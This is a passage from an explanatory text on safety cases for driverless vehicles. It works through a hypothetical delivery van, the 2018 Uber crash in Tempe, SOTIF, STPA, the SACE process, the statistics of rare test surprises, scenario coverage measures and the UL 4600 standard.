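To accept premise 1, engineers would have to know which conditions matter before they know how the van can go wrong. Hawkins and colleagues describe a passenger shuttle whose cameras work badly when strong sunlight falls at an acute angle to the road, so that it may drive too close to the footpath. The sun's angle matters because of those particular cameras, and fitting different ones could remove that condition and add another. The best reply is to treat the ODD as provisional, revise it whenever engineers learn something about the components, and compare it with what vehicles record on the road. A developer can also make the premise more believable by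 narrowing the ODD, say to a single bus lane, but the van then delivers fewer parcels.

Premise 2 covers far more situations than anyone can test, including some that nobody has listed. The developer can reply that the van does not need to recognise everything it meets. A van that brakes for any solid object in its path will stop for a piano, if its sensors cover its full height. General rules like this extend the argument to unlisted situations. They also cause needless stops, such as for a drifting plastic bag, and each needless stop carries a small risk.

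A human driver who sees snow covering the road knows that conditions have changed. Koopman (2024), a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, notes that without a driver the system has to enforce its own operational limits, which is the difficulty with premise 3. Hawkins and colleagues describe a farm robot that may work in rain but not in snow. As the temperature falls, rain turns to sleet and then to snow, and the robot cannot tell when conditions passed its limit. A flash flood comes without warning. Sensors are also noisy and slow, and near a limit the system may switch rapidly between classifying conditions as inside and outside it.

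Engineers can respond by making the van's own limit stricter than the real one. In another of Hawkins and colleagues' examples, a drone can safely fly in winds below 15 km/h with gusts up to 20 km/h, but it uses a simpler limit of 12 km/h. The van could treat any rain or sleet below 3°C as snow, though it would then miss some deliveries on cold, wet days. Margins work only for limits that somebody has defined and that the van can measure, at least indirectly, so they can't be set for conditions nobody thought of.

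Premise 4 can fail when the planned escape is unavailable. Suppose the van's plan is to park in a side street, but it is market day and every side street is full. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) separates the fallback a vehicle has by design from the one it can achieve in a particular scene. Blocked shoulders, sun glare and poor positioning can make the achievable fallback worse than the designed one. The paper proposes four classes of fallback capability and would assign a class only for stated faults and conditions, using the lower end of the confidence interval for the success rate. The developer could also have the van check continuously for a reachable stopping place, and keep it off any stretch of road without one.

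Handing control to a person is a poor substitute. Hawkins and colleagues cite evidence that a driver who takes over from an automated car can need around 35 seconds to steer steadily. At 50 km/h, the van would travel almost 500 metres in that time.

The objection to premise 5 is that even a successful stop may be dangerous. A van standing in a live traffic lane just beyond a bend may be hit from behind. In a tunnel, it may block a fire engine, and anyone trapped behind the van has few ways out. Shinde and colleagues give their lowest class to a fallback whose end point creates unacceptable risks of its own. The developer's best reply is that "minimal" means the least dangerous option available, which is sometimes to keep driving. If a shuttle's long-range sensors fail, for example, it can drive slowly to a safe place using its short-range ones. But then the safety case has to compare the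 options, with evidence for each, and cannot label every standstill "safe".

Premises 3, 4 and 5 help only with conditions outside the ODD. If something unexpected happens inside it, such as on a dry afternoon at 40 km/h, the van detects no crossed limit, and the safety argument depends entirely on premise 2.

### The crash in Tempe

The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 was inside its ODD. Uber allowed testing there by day or night at up to 45 mph (72 km/h), on urban and rural roads other than highways, but not in heavy rain or snow. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the car was travelling at about 45 mph on a dry, lit city road just before 10 p.m. The pedestrian was a woman pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crossing.

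The software predicted where an object would go from its past movement and from a "goal" that depended on its type. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, normally received the goal of continuing along that lane. Pedestrians away from a crossing received no goal. The software could still predict that they would cross, but only from their observed movement and only while it kept classifying them as pedestrians. It never classified the woman as a pedestrian, and each time it changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of her movement.

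| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
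| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

When the software finally recognised an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because it was concerned about false alarms. After that second, the hardest braking the software was allowed to use could no longer prevent the collision, and in that situation it was designed only to slow the car gradually. The car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h). The safety driver had been watching a television show on her phone.

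The car was about 107 metres away when its radar first detected her, and it could have stopped in less than 45 metres even within the software's limits on braking. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber later told investigators its revised software would have identified her correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

Uber's safety drivers already knew about this condition. The fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, and the drivers occasionally met people crossing in the middle of a block and were trained for it. But the software had no adequate way of dealing with it, and the NTSB concluded that Uber had not adequately managed a risk it should have anticipated. A longer list of conditions would not have helped unless somebody had also checked how the software handled each one.

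### Harm without a fault

The Tempe car's driving system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. ISO 26262, the main safety standard for the electronics in conventional cars, covers malfunctions, such as a sensor that stops working. As Shinde and colleagues explain, its companion standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise when the system does what its designers intended but the intended behaviour is not good enough. The standard's term for its subject is "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF.

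This kind of harm requires both a weakness in the design, which may have no effect for years, and a triggering condition, a circumstance that turns the weakness into dangerous behaviour. If low sun on a wet road dazzles the van's camera, the weakness is the camera's limited ability to cope with glare, and the triggering condition is the combination of sun and water. In Tempe, the weaknesses included the missing goal and the discarded record of movement, and the triggering condition was a person walking a bicycle across the road.

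ISO 21448 sorts scenarios into four areas, according to whether the developer knows about them and whether the system handles them safely.

| Area | Example for the van | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Known and safe | A pedestrian uses a marked crossing in daylight | Confirms by testing that it stays safe |
| Known and unsafe | Low sun on a wet road dazzles the camera | Improves the design or restricts the ODD |
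| Unknown and unsafe | A piano hangs over the road | Searches for such scenarios, to make them known |
| Unknown and safe | Somebody leads a llama along the road, and the van stops as it would for a horse | Nothing specific, although the search may turn it up |

The developer must reduce both unsafe areas until the remaining risk is acceptable. It can test how the van behaves in each known unsafe scenario, but it can only estimate the size of the unknown unsafe area. If it finds fewer new scenarios over time, that may mean either that few remain or that it is searching less imaginatively.

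The table also doesn't specify who has to know about a scenario for it to count as "known". The Tempe safety drivers knew that people crossed in the middle of the block. If they had never told the engineers, the safety analysis would still have treated the scenario as "unknown". A developer should therefore interview the people who work in the vehicles before deciding which scenarios belong in each area.

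### Looking for hazards in the control loop

Traditional methods of finding hazards look for failures. In failure modes and effects analysis, engineers go through the parts one by one, asking how each could fail and what would follow. In fault tree analysis, they start from an accident and work back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Both methods can miss an accident in which every part works.

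System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from control instead. Its developer is Nancy Leveson, whose objection to safety cases featured in the discussion of confirmation bias. The analysis has four steps:

1. Define the losses to avoid, such as a death, and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control loops. In each loop a controller gives commands, the thing it controls responds, and feedback returns to the controller, which keeps an internal picture of the situation.
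3. For each command, identify when it would be dangerous not to give it, to give it, to give it too early, too late or in the wrong order, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long.
4. Work out how each of those errors could come about. The causes include broken parts, but also missing feedback and a controller whose picture of the situation is wrong.

For braking in Tempe, the third step would include "the system does not brake when somebody is crossing" and "the system brakes too late". In the fourth, the analysts would ask how the software could get a person's path wrong. It might not allow for people crossing outside a marked crossing, or it might discard a person's past movement each time it changes their classification. The one-second delay would appear under braking too late, but it would not appear in a list of failures because it was a deliberate feature.

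The same method covers the people who operate and supervise the car. The safety driver was the controller in a second loop, and the software did not alert her when it began withholding braking. Uber's managers were controllers in a third loop. They could check on safety drivers by reviewing recordings but, according to the NTSB, rarely did. An analysis limited to the car's components would have missed both weaknesses.

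STPA suits an open environment because analysts start from the few things the van can do rather than trying to list everything it might meet. They don't need to imagine a piano to ask how the van could register the road as clear when it is not, and "the object is above the sensor's field of view" is a fairly obvious answer. But analysts still have to think of the answers themselves, and the right ones for Tempe are much easier to find after reading the accident report.

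### SACE, stage by stage

Hawkins and colleagues, from the University of York, offer a complete process for building such an argument in their guidance, SACE. They first issued it in July 2022, and version 1.1, which followed on 27 July 2026, mainly changed the last stage. The argument's top claim is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. Below this, separate branches cover operation inside and outside the defined context, much as in the five premises. Each of the eight stages ends with a template in Goal Structuring Notation for that part of the argument.

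1. *Operating context.* Engineers define what the system does by itself, the domain in which it does it, and the scenarios it may meet there. They check the scenarios through expert review, simulation and comparison with field data.
2. *Hazardous scenarios.* Engineers break each scenario into steps and find the points where the system makes a decision. At each point they combine what is really there, what the system believes is there, and each available option. If the van enters a roundabout because it has missed a cyclist, the danger is obvious. If it stops for a cyclist who does not exist, a car may run into the back of it.
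3. *Safe operating concept.* Engineers write requirements for the behaviour of the whole vehicle that would make each hazardous scenario acceptable. They may add a reduced operating domain for use after a failure, such as a lower speed limit when a long-range sensor stops working.
4. *Safety requirements.* Engineers translate these into requirements for each subsystem and then each component, and justify that the original intent has survived. "Keep enough distance to stop" may become a limit on the delay in a particular computer.
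5. *Design.* Engineers justify their main design decisions, including how the system copes with the unexpected, tolerates faults and monitors itself. Two identical sensors give little protection against a condition that defeats both, so backup components have to differ.
6. *Hazardous failures.* A design can meet all its requirements and still do something else that is dangerous. Engineers look for such behaviour with prompts such as "part of", when the system detects only part of an object, and "erroneous but credible", when its information is wrong but plausible.
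7. *Operation outside the context.* Engineers show that the system recognises the boundary of its domain, crosses it safely and has a strategy for minimising risk on the other side. STPA is one of the suggested methods for finding hazards there.
8. *Verification.* Engineers show by testing, simulation or mathematical proof that the system meets its requirements. They also have to justify that the tests cover enough of the domain, including rare and dangerous events.

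The stages are iterative. If engineers discover a hazard during design, they return to stage 2 and review everything that depends on it. The process ends when the system goes into service. Hawkins and colleagues take the definition of "sufficiently safe" as given.

Stage 2 improves on a plain list of hazards because it makes engineers consider false beliefs systematically. Stage 1 is weaker. Its template claims that the relevant scenarios are "completely and correctly identified", but Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can list every scenario on an urban street, so by their own account the claim is false there. A more defensible version would claim that the search was thorough and that the design copes with whatever the search missed, which is closer to what they recommend in the text. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024), which adapts the method to trains, describes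 SACE as meant for "complex but known design domains". A fenced railway line fits that description much better than a shopping street does.

### The arithmetic of rare surprises

Koopman's *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) warns that test driving may not close the gaps if surprises come from a "heavy tail", meaning a very large number of kinds that are each very rare. Engineers could then keep recording surprises and fixing the software without ever achieving acceptable safety.

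A simple calculation shows why. In each of two hypothetical districts, a test vehicle meets a surprise every 10,000 km on average. The first district has 10,000 kinds of surprise, and a vehicle meets each kind once per 100 million km on average. The second has only 100 kinds, and a vehicle meets each once per million km. If surprises occur independently at a constant rate, the probability of having met a given kind at least once is 1 − e^(−d/m), where d is the distance driven and m is the average distance between encounters with that kind. After 10 million km, this probability is 1 − e^(−0.1), or 9.5%, in the first district and 1 − e^(−10), or more than 99.99%, in the second.

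| | Many rare kinds | Few common kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 10,000 | 100 |
| Distance between encounters with one kind | 100 million km | 1 million km |
| Distance between surprises at the start | 10,000 km | 10,000 km |
| Surprises met in 10 million km | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Different kinds met | About 950 | Almost certainly all 100 |
| Distance between surprises after fixing every kind met | About 11,000 km | Hardly any surprises remain |

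In the first district, perfectly fixing about 950 problems could reduce the rate of surprises by less than 10%. Forty vans, each driving 100 km a day, would take nearly seven years to cover 10 million km. To encounter 90% of the kinds of surprise, they would need to drive about 230 million km, which would take more than 150 years.

The engineers can tell which district they are in from their log. In the second district, each kind would appear about ten times, while in the first, about 905 of the 950 kinds would appear only once. I. J. Good and Alan Turing showed that the share of encounters with kinds seen only once is a good estimate of the share of the total rate that comes from kinds not yet seen. In the first district, that is about 905 in 1,000, or 90%. A log full of one-off events is therefore a bad sign, even if the engineers have fixed all of them. The estimate depends on how finely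 they divide events into kinds, and it assumes that the district does not change.

The example is pessimistic in one respect, since one fix often deals with several related kinds of surprise. A sensor that covers the full height of the van would help with the piano, a sagging cable and a low banner. Suppose the 10,000 kinds fall into 1,000 families of ten, and fixing one member fixes the whole family. A vehicle would then meet each family once per 10 million km on average. After 10 million km it would have met 63% of the families, so the rate of surprises would fall by 63% instead of 9.5%. This is a strong argument for finding the general weakness behind each surprise. However, a fix may introduce a new problem, and a surprise that has not yet occurred may be worse than all the others.

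*Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* compares severe crashes to winning a lottery in reverse. A sample of lottery tickets will contain plenty of small prizes but probably not the grand prize, which matters most. Similarly, a test fleet may record thousands of harmless oddities without encountering a fatal one. Most surprises do not end in a crash, so the rates in the table are not accident rates.

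No developer can complete such a search before launch. Eriksson (2026), in *A Laboratory on the Road*, concludes that the European Union's approval rules for automated driving have the same limitation. Regulators limit the ODD and test the vehicle in selected scenarios, but uncertainty remains when it reaches the market, so testing in effect continues on public roads.

### Measuring whether test scenarios represent the domain

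Because testing by distance alone is inefficient, developers also test the system in chosen scenarios, many of them simulated. According to *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026), the PEGASUS project introduced a systematic method for this because testing by distance was impractical. Engineers describe a type of situation, such as a car cutting in, and vary its speeds and distances in simulation, on test tracks and on the road. Someone must then show that the chosen scenarios are enough.

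One approach is to measure coverage, which *SCOUT* (2025) defines as the degree to which a data set includes all possible conditions, behaviours and hazards in the ODD. Nobody can count "all possible" conditions, so in practice engineers divide the domain into categories and calculate the share that contain at least one scenario. The result depends heavily on what they count. For example, they might describe the van's surroundings by five features with two values each, such as wet or dry and day or night. Two scenarios with opposite values for every feature would include all ten values, but only half of the 40 possible pairs of values and two of the 32 complete combinations.

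*WM-Cov* (2026) therefore combines coverage of single features with coverage of pairs, on the grounds that driving failures often come from an interaction between the context and the vehicle's behaviour. Pair coverage would reveal that nobody had tested a wet road at night, but it might not reveal that nobody had tested a wet road at night in heavy traffic.

Full coverage still says nothing about proportions. If 30% of the van's driving is in rain but only 10% of its test scenarios are, the overall pass rate will mainly reflect dry roads. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, at the University of Warwick, measure this mismatch with the total variation distance:

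D = ½ Σ |pₖ − qₖ|

Here pₖ is the share of scenarios in category k, and qₖ is the share of real driving in that category. In the rain example, D is ½ × (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2. A value of 0 means the proportions match exactly, and 1 means the scenarios and the real driving have no category in common.

Nobody knows the proportions exactly, so the Warwick team estimates them by combining observations with a prior belief. The right weight for that belief is also uncertain, so they let it range from the equivalent of 5 observations to 20. Suppose the van's engineers expect 10% of trips to be on wet nights. If they then observe 20 wet nights in 100 trips, the estimate is between 18.3% and 19.5%, depending on the weight. With 2 wet nights in 10 trips, it is between 13.3% and 16.7%. The wider range shows that they need more data, which a single figure would have hidden. The distance D also becomes a range.

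In the team's worked example, 1,600 synthetic scenarios fall into 32 categories of weather, road, time of day, traffic and speed. The distance comes out between 0.0011 and 0.0045, a nearly perfect match, which is surprising because the team deliberately included extra scenarios with bad weather, night driving and other difficult conditions. The published settings put the scenarios about 0.11 away from the prior belief about the roads. The final distance can be so much smaller only if the supposed observations of real driving had almost the same proportions as the scenarios. The example therefore serves its stated purpose of demonstrating the calculation, but it is not evidence that any actual set of scenarios is representative. The team also warns that in practice the scenarios and the estimate of real conditions often come from the same limited data, which can hide shared biases.

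Representing the domain also conflicts with finding dangerous weaknesses. In a set of scenarios with realistic proportions, a situation that occurs once per 100 million km would hardly ever appear. To find out how the van handles it, testers have to include it far more often than it occurs. They can still use the results to estimate the overall risk if they reduce the weight of the extra scenarios accordingly.

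None of these measures detects a condition for which there is no category. A set of scenarios could match the district's weather, roads, hours, traffic and speeds perfectly without containing a hanging object. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) describes a measure that comes closer to detecting such a condition. It credits De Gelder and colleagues with two types of coverage: how much of the ODD the recorded scenarios cover, and how much of the recorded driving fits the developer's catalogue of scenarios. If 2% of the van's recorded driving fits nothing in the catalogue, its engineers have direct evidence that the catalogue is incomplete and know which recordings to examine first. They would still miss whatever the sensors failed to record, such as a piano hanging above the laser beam.

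## UL 4600: what a case for a driverless vehicle must cover

UL 4600 is a voluntary American standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision. It lists many topics, and a developer that follows it must write a safety case covering every one that matters for its vehicle. A developer's own catalogue of scenarios contains only what its engineers have imagined or recorded, and the list adds topics that other people have thought of.

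### From Tempe to three editions

Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a non-profit organisation that writes safety standards, held an event on 26 April 2018, about a month after the Tempe crash. Mike Wagner, the head of Edge Case Research, gave a talk there on driverless vehicles, and Deborah Prince of UL then began discussing a standard with him. According to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, Wagner's colleague Philip Koopman was the lead technical contributor. A panel of 31 experts approved the standard after receiving hundreds of comments. The panel included people from developers such as Uber and Aurora, an insurer, the US Department of Transportation and a consumer group, the Center for Auto Safety.

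UL published the first edition on 1 April 2020 and the second on 15 March 2022. The second revised the requirements on safety cases, risk assessment, sensors and object tracking. UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022) lists a new requirement that occupants can get out safely whenever they want. UL had planned a separate standard for driverless trucks, but UL Standards & Engagement's *Second Edition of UL 4600 Published* reports that the experts found too little difference between trucks and cars to justify one.

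The third edition, dated 17 March 2023, therefore added heavy trucks. It also added requirements for after an incident. UL Standards & Engagement's *Discussing Autonomous Trucking Standards with International Stakeholders* (2023) summarises these as covering crashed vehicles left in unsafe positions, parts that may switch on or carry power, and instructions for handling the vehicle safely. If the delivery van ended up on its side, for example, firefighters would need to know how to stop its motor from starting.

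UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) appears to be the latest edition of the standard. In June 2026, the American National Standards Institute's catalogue still listed it as the most recent, although UL had originally expected to update the standard about once a year.

### The same definition with a different meaning of "safe"

UL 4600 takes its definition of a safety case from Defence Standard 00-56, according to Koopman and Widen's *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024). Both require a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that makes a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid case" that the system is safe in its particular use and surroundings. UL 4600's wording differs from clause 9.1 of the MOD's Issue 4 only by a comma. In *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023), the publisher, UL Standards & Engagement, writes "comprehensive"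 instead of "comprehensible", which is a different requirement because a case can cover everything and still be hard to understand.

The two standards differ much more in the definitions behind that sentence.

| | Defence Standard 00-56, Issue 8 | UL 4600 |
|---|---|---|
| What must be safe | Products, services and/or systems | The "item", meaning the vehicle and everything else its safety relies on |
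| What counts as harm | Death, injury and damage to health | Any substantial loss, including damage to property or the environment and injury to animals |
| How low the risk must be | ALARP and tolerable | As low as the safety case itself specifies |

For the van, the item could include the depot's inspections and the service that supplies its maps. The last row matters most. Under UL 4600, "safe" means that the remaining risk is acceptable as the safety case defines it, so the developer sets the target and then argues that the van meets it. Koopman and Widen acknowledge that this gives latitude to whoever writes the case. The definition alone would not stop a developer from choosing a lenient target.

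Koopman has since proposed a replacement definition. It would require the argument to be "sound" instead of "valid" and to show that the system meets "a comprehensive set of safety constraints". One advantage is that a constraint such as "do not obstruct a fire engine" applies even if the total number of injuries is low. The proposal also drops the phrase "in a given environment". Koopman and Widen object that older definitions could leave it to a pilot or driver to keep the system within its limits.

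### Topics instead of tests

UL 4600 contains no driving test or pass mark, and it does not fix the order of work. UL confirms that the standard sets no acceptable level of risk and requires no particular technology, so a developer can leave out laser sensors if it can show that the vehicle is safe without them. UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020) requires a few specific work products, such as a hazard log, but accepts any reasonable method of finding hazards.

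According to *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024), chapters 5 to 17 of UL 4600 set out what the safety case must contain. The questions in the table are illustrative.

| Chapter | Subject | A question it raises about the van |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Safety case and arguments | Does evidence support each claim? |
| 6 | Risk assessment | How large is the risk from all hazards together? |
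| 7 | Interaction with people | Can a cyclist tell what the van is about to do? |
| 8 | Autonomy functions | Do the sensors and the detector work well enough in the district? |
| 9 | Software and systems engineering | Which software version produced each item of field data? |
| 10 | Dependability | What does the van do if a computer fails? |
| 11 | Data and networking | What happens if the van loses its mobile connection? |
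| 12 | Verification, validation and testing | Do the simulations match real streets? |
| 13 | Tools, off-the-shelf parts and older components | Could an error in the simulator hide a fault in the van? |
| 14 | Lifecycle | Could a software update create a new hazard? |
| 15 | Maintenance | Who cleans the cameras, and how often? |
| 16 | Metrics and safety performance indicators | Which measurements would reveal that a claim is false? |
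| 17 | Assessment | Who checked the case? |

Several of these chapters go beyond the vehicle's driving. Chapter 5 includes the developer's safety culture and highly recommends measuring it. Chapter 11 concerns a problem that robotaxi companies have already had. Koopman and Widen describe vehicles stranded together after a concert elsewhere overloaded the mobile network.

The standard mostly excludes people who drive or supervise the vehicle. UL (2023) does not cover how effective safety drivers and remote drivers are, or how much warning a person needs before taking control. UL 4600 followed the Tempe crash, yet it would not have covered one of the crash's main causes, an inattentive safety driver. If an employee steers the van remotely around a fallen tree, the standard covers whether the van receives and carries out the commands correctly, but a separate argument must address whether the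 employee can see well enough to steer.

The lists were written with road vehicles in mind. Many of the topics also apply to mining trucks or farm machines, but the first edition was not written specifically to cover these, so their developers have to add topics of their own.

### Prompts, and how to leave one out

Each chapter consists of numbered clauses, which are the requirements, and each clause has a list of "prompt elements", or points that the safety case should address. They range from lightning striking a moving vehicle to black tyre treads lying on fresh black asphalt. Prompts have four grades, which determine how freely a developer may omit them:

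- *Mandatory* prompts apply to every safety case.
- *Required* prompts also apply unless they are incompatible with the vehicle. A developer whose software learned nothing from data could omit one about training data.
- *Highly recommended* prompts describe good practice, and the developer needs to record a reason for omitting one.
- *Recommended* prompts are optional suggestions.

One highly recommended prompt is to add up the risks of all hazards. Suppose the van has 200 hazards, each likely to injure somebody once in 10,000 years of driving by one van. In a fleet of 40, any one hazard would cause an injury about once in 250 years, which sounds negligible, but all 200 together would cause one every 15 months.

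A developer can also narrow the operational design domain so that a topic no longer arises in normal driving, but it then has to argue that the exclusion creates no unacceptable risk. In UL's example, a developer that excludes snow still has to deal with unforecast snow that starts during a trip. It might argue that the vehicle can stop safely in its lane, and provide evidence that snow is so rare where it operates that the occasional stop is an acceptable risk. In another example, a developer that excludes unpaved roads also has to deal with paved roads that have temporarily lost their markings during resurfacing.

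The lists also include known mistakes, called pitfalls. These are useful because listing a topic does not correct a false belief about it, such as that 2,000 successful runs with one dummy show that a detector recognises people. Ratiu and colleagues point to a similar warning in chapter 16, where a note rules out relying only on measurements of past harm.

UL describes its requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient". It expects developers to add topics that matter for their own vehicle and its surroundings, which may include hazards as unusual as a piano hanging over the road.

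### One clause in the van's case

Clause 8.4.1 concerns perception, the part of the system that works out what is around the vehicle. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021), which used the draft that the panel voted on, explains that the developer must support the claim of acceptable perception with at least two figures. These are the false negative rate, which is the share of real objects that the system misses, and the false positive rate, which measures how often it reports objects that do not exist.

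In the van's argument, the matching claim is C3, that the detector reports any pedestrian in view 40 metres ahead. The evidence is the detector's results on 20,000 marked images. Suppose 12,000 of them show one pedestrian each at that distance and the detector misses 60, a false negative rate of 0.5%. The other 8,000 show no pedestrian, but the detector reports a pedestrian in 24 of them, a false positive rate of 0.3%.

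These figures show that C3 is false as written, because the detector misses some pedestrians. The developer has to replace it with a claim about how often the detector misses someone, and then explain why that rate is low enough to keep injuries within the limit. The standard sets no threshold for either rate.

An assessor might next ask who the 60 missed pedestrians were, because the overall false negative rate of 0.5% does not show differences between groups. If 1,500 of the pedestrians were children and the detector missed 45 of them, its false negative rate for children is 3%, about 20 times the rate for adults.

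False positives affect a different branch of the argument, C9, which is about braking without cause. If the camera takes ten images a second, a false positive rate of 0.3% means the system detects a non-existent pedestrian about every 33 seconds. The developer might reply that the van brakes only after three detections in a row. If errors were independent, three false detections in a row would have a probability of 0.003³ per image, or occur about once in 43 days of continuous driving. But a poster that resembles a person in one image will probably resemble one in the next, so the assessor should ask for results from continuous video as well as separate images. Waiting for three detections can also delay braking for a real pedestrian, so the developer has to check that the van still meets C4's limit of 0.3 seconds.

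### Who checks conformance

The standard requires a self-assessment of the safety case by the development team and an independent assessment by people outside it. According to Koopman's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, which describes the first edition, the independent assessor mainly checked whether the case was complete and traceable. *ANSI/UL 4600 Version 2 (2022)* (2022) explains that the second edition also requires the assessor to examine the technical substance. For the van's detector, that means judging whether 20,000 images are adequate evidence, as well as confirming that the claim refers to a report about them.

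The assessor may be an employee of the developer if the relationship is at arm's length, but Koopman encourages companies to hire an outside firm instead. An employee may know the vehicle better and get quicker access to it, but also depends on the company for a salary and may find it hard to delay a launch. But the company pays an outside assessor too, and in the Nimrod case an outside firm, QinetiQ, approved reports it had not read.

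A developer that conforms to the standard receives no certificate or safety mark. The assessor reports how far the developer has met the standard, without disclosing the contents of the case, and the developer does not have to publish the report. Koopman told Mobility Engineering Technology that "the only people that know about it are the people in the room". UL, the standards organisation, does not sell assessments, although a related company does.

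### ISO 26262 and the missing driver

ISO 26262 covers harm from malfunctions in a vehicle's electronics. It defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, but counts only harm to people. UL 4600 is compatible with ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, and a developer can use compliance with either standard as part of the safety case. The safety case could not rely on ISO 26262 alone, because a vehicle can cause problems without malfunctioning. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with its work, and Koopman and Widen note that these often involved a vehicle that had stopped to avoid a crash.

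Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazard by severity, exposure and controllability. Severity is how badly the hazard could injure people, and exposure is how often the vehicle is in a situation where the hazard could cause harm. Controllability is the ability to avoid harm "through the timely reactions of the driver", rated from C0 (generally controllable) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control). The three ratings determine how rigorous the development must be, on a scale from A to D. For a fault that could kill somebody in an everyday driving situation, the level is D if drivers could hardly prevent the harm, but only B if nearly all of them could.

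The van has no driver whose reactions could count toward a controllability rating. Its developer could cautiously rate every hazard C3, but the ratings would then not distinguish a fault that a backup system can handle from one that nothing can.

Shinde and colleagues, several of whom work for the driverless truck company Torc Robotics, propose two measures to fill this gap. One is "transferability", the system's ability to hand over to a fallback and reach a minimal risk condition in time, without creating new hazards. The time allowed depends on how soon a fault could cause harm. If the van's main computer fails at 50 km/h with a stationary lorry 60 metres ahead, and the van needs 25 metres to stop, it can travel 35 metres before it must brake. That gives the fallback about 2.5 seconds to detect the failure and start braking.

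The four classes run from T0, an uninterrupted and fully backed-up transition, to T3, no usable fallback. To find the gap between design and reality, engineers subtract the class they designed for from the class that the evidence supports in a particular scene:

ΔT = T(achievable) − T(designed)

If the van's developer claims T0 but on market day the van can only stop in its lane, the evidence may support no better than T2, which makes ΔT 2. Under the proposal, a gap of two or more invalidates the claim for those conditions, so the developer has to change the design or keep the vans away from the market. If the gap is one, the developer may instead qualify the claim or do more testing.

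The van's evidence includes 40 real stops. The class depends on the lower 95% confidence bound of the success rate. Even if all 40 stops succeeded, that bound would be 0.05^(1/40), or about 93%, so these stops alone could not rule out one failure in every 14 attempts.

"Predictability", the second measure, is how well other road users can anticipate what the vehicle will do before they have to react. Engineers would use studies with human observers to compare its movements with what a pedestrian, a cyclist or a truck driver would expect in the same scene. The measure is sensible, because a vehicle that brakes for no visible reason is dangerous to follow. But it shifts some of the reliance that ISO 26262 placed on a trained driver to people who never agreed to the task, including a four-year-old at the kerb who may not anticipate anything.

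Shinde and colleagues offer the measures as a supplement for standards bodies to consider. They leave the numerical thresholds for each class to be set separately for each type of vehicle and set of conditions. Transferability is more immediately useful than predictability because engineers can measure it by deliberately causing faults. Measuring predictability requires a model of what other people expect, which is difficult to validate.

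### Box-ticking, errors and secrecy

The first edition had 281 pages, and a common complaint is that it is too long. A hurried team could write one sentence for each prompt and produce a document that looks complete but contains little thought. Koopman replies that developers only have to deal with what matters, and that the list helps them avoid missing it. This is reasonable for a company that wants to find its mistakes, but it does little about companies that want to finish quickly, because someone still has to decide what matters.

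The lists help with confirmation bias because people from rival companies, insurers and consumer groups chose many of the questions beforehand. The developer can still give a weak answer, but an assessor can spot a weak answer much more easily than a question nobody asked. The length of the lists seems worth the risk of box-ticking, provided that the assessor examines the answers rather than only checking that they exist.

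A complete case can still be wrong. The van's developer could address every prompt about perception with figures from images that happened to include no wheelchair users. The developer could also conform to the standard while aiming for a level of risk that the town would reject, because UL does not specify in the standard how much risk society should accept. A statement that a vehicle conforms to UL 4600 therefore means little unless the developer also discloses its acceptance criterion.

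The standard does not require that disclosure. Companies have legitimate reasons to protect their designs, and engineers may record doubts more frankly in a document that competitors won't see. But without it, residents of the district could not tell whether the van's developer had followed UL 4600 carefully, carelessly or not at all. The developer could publish its top-level claims, its acceptance criterion and the assessor's name without revealing how its software works.

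### Who uses the standard

UL 4600's early industry supporters included Aurora, Baidu, Intel, Nissan and Uber, along with the insurers Liberty Mutual, AXA XL and Munich Re, according to a presentation by Fratrik and Nneji (2020) of Edge Case Research. Their support is not evidence of conformance, and some of these companies had helped to write the standard.

Waymo was more reserved, calling UL 4600 a "suggested standard" in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020). According to UL Standards & Engagement, Waymo's later paper on its safety case and Aurora's introduction to safety cases both refer to the standard. UL Standards & Engagement accepts that companies may use it as guidance. A reference to the standard does not show that a company has passed both assessments. In *FOSDEM talk by Paul Sherwood* (2025), a mailing list discussion, Koopman writes that some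 developers have publicly resisted being held to standards. In his experience, their engineers tend to see the value, but senior managers do not want to be accountable for compliance. Koopman has an interest in the standard's success, and he names no companies.

UL reported in June 2023 that China was adopting UL 4600 as a national standard and that Japan's National Institute of Informatics was studying it. Engineers also combine it with newer documents. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) treats it and ISO 5083, another standard for automated driving, as complementary. The standard's publisher now promotes UL 4600 as a way to meet a proposed American law on driverless trucks. Anyone can read the third edition online for free, so a small developer can use it as a checklist without paying for an assessment.

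## Arguing about components that learned their behaviour

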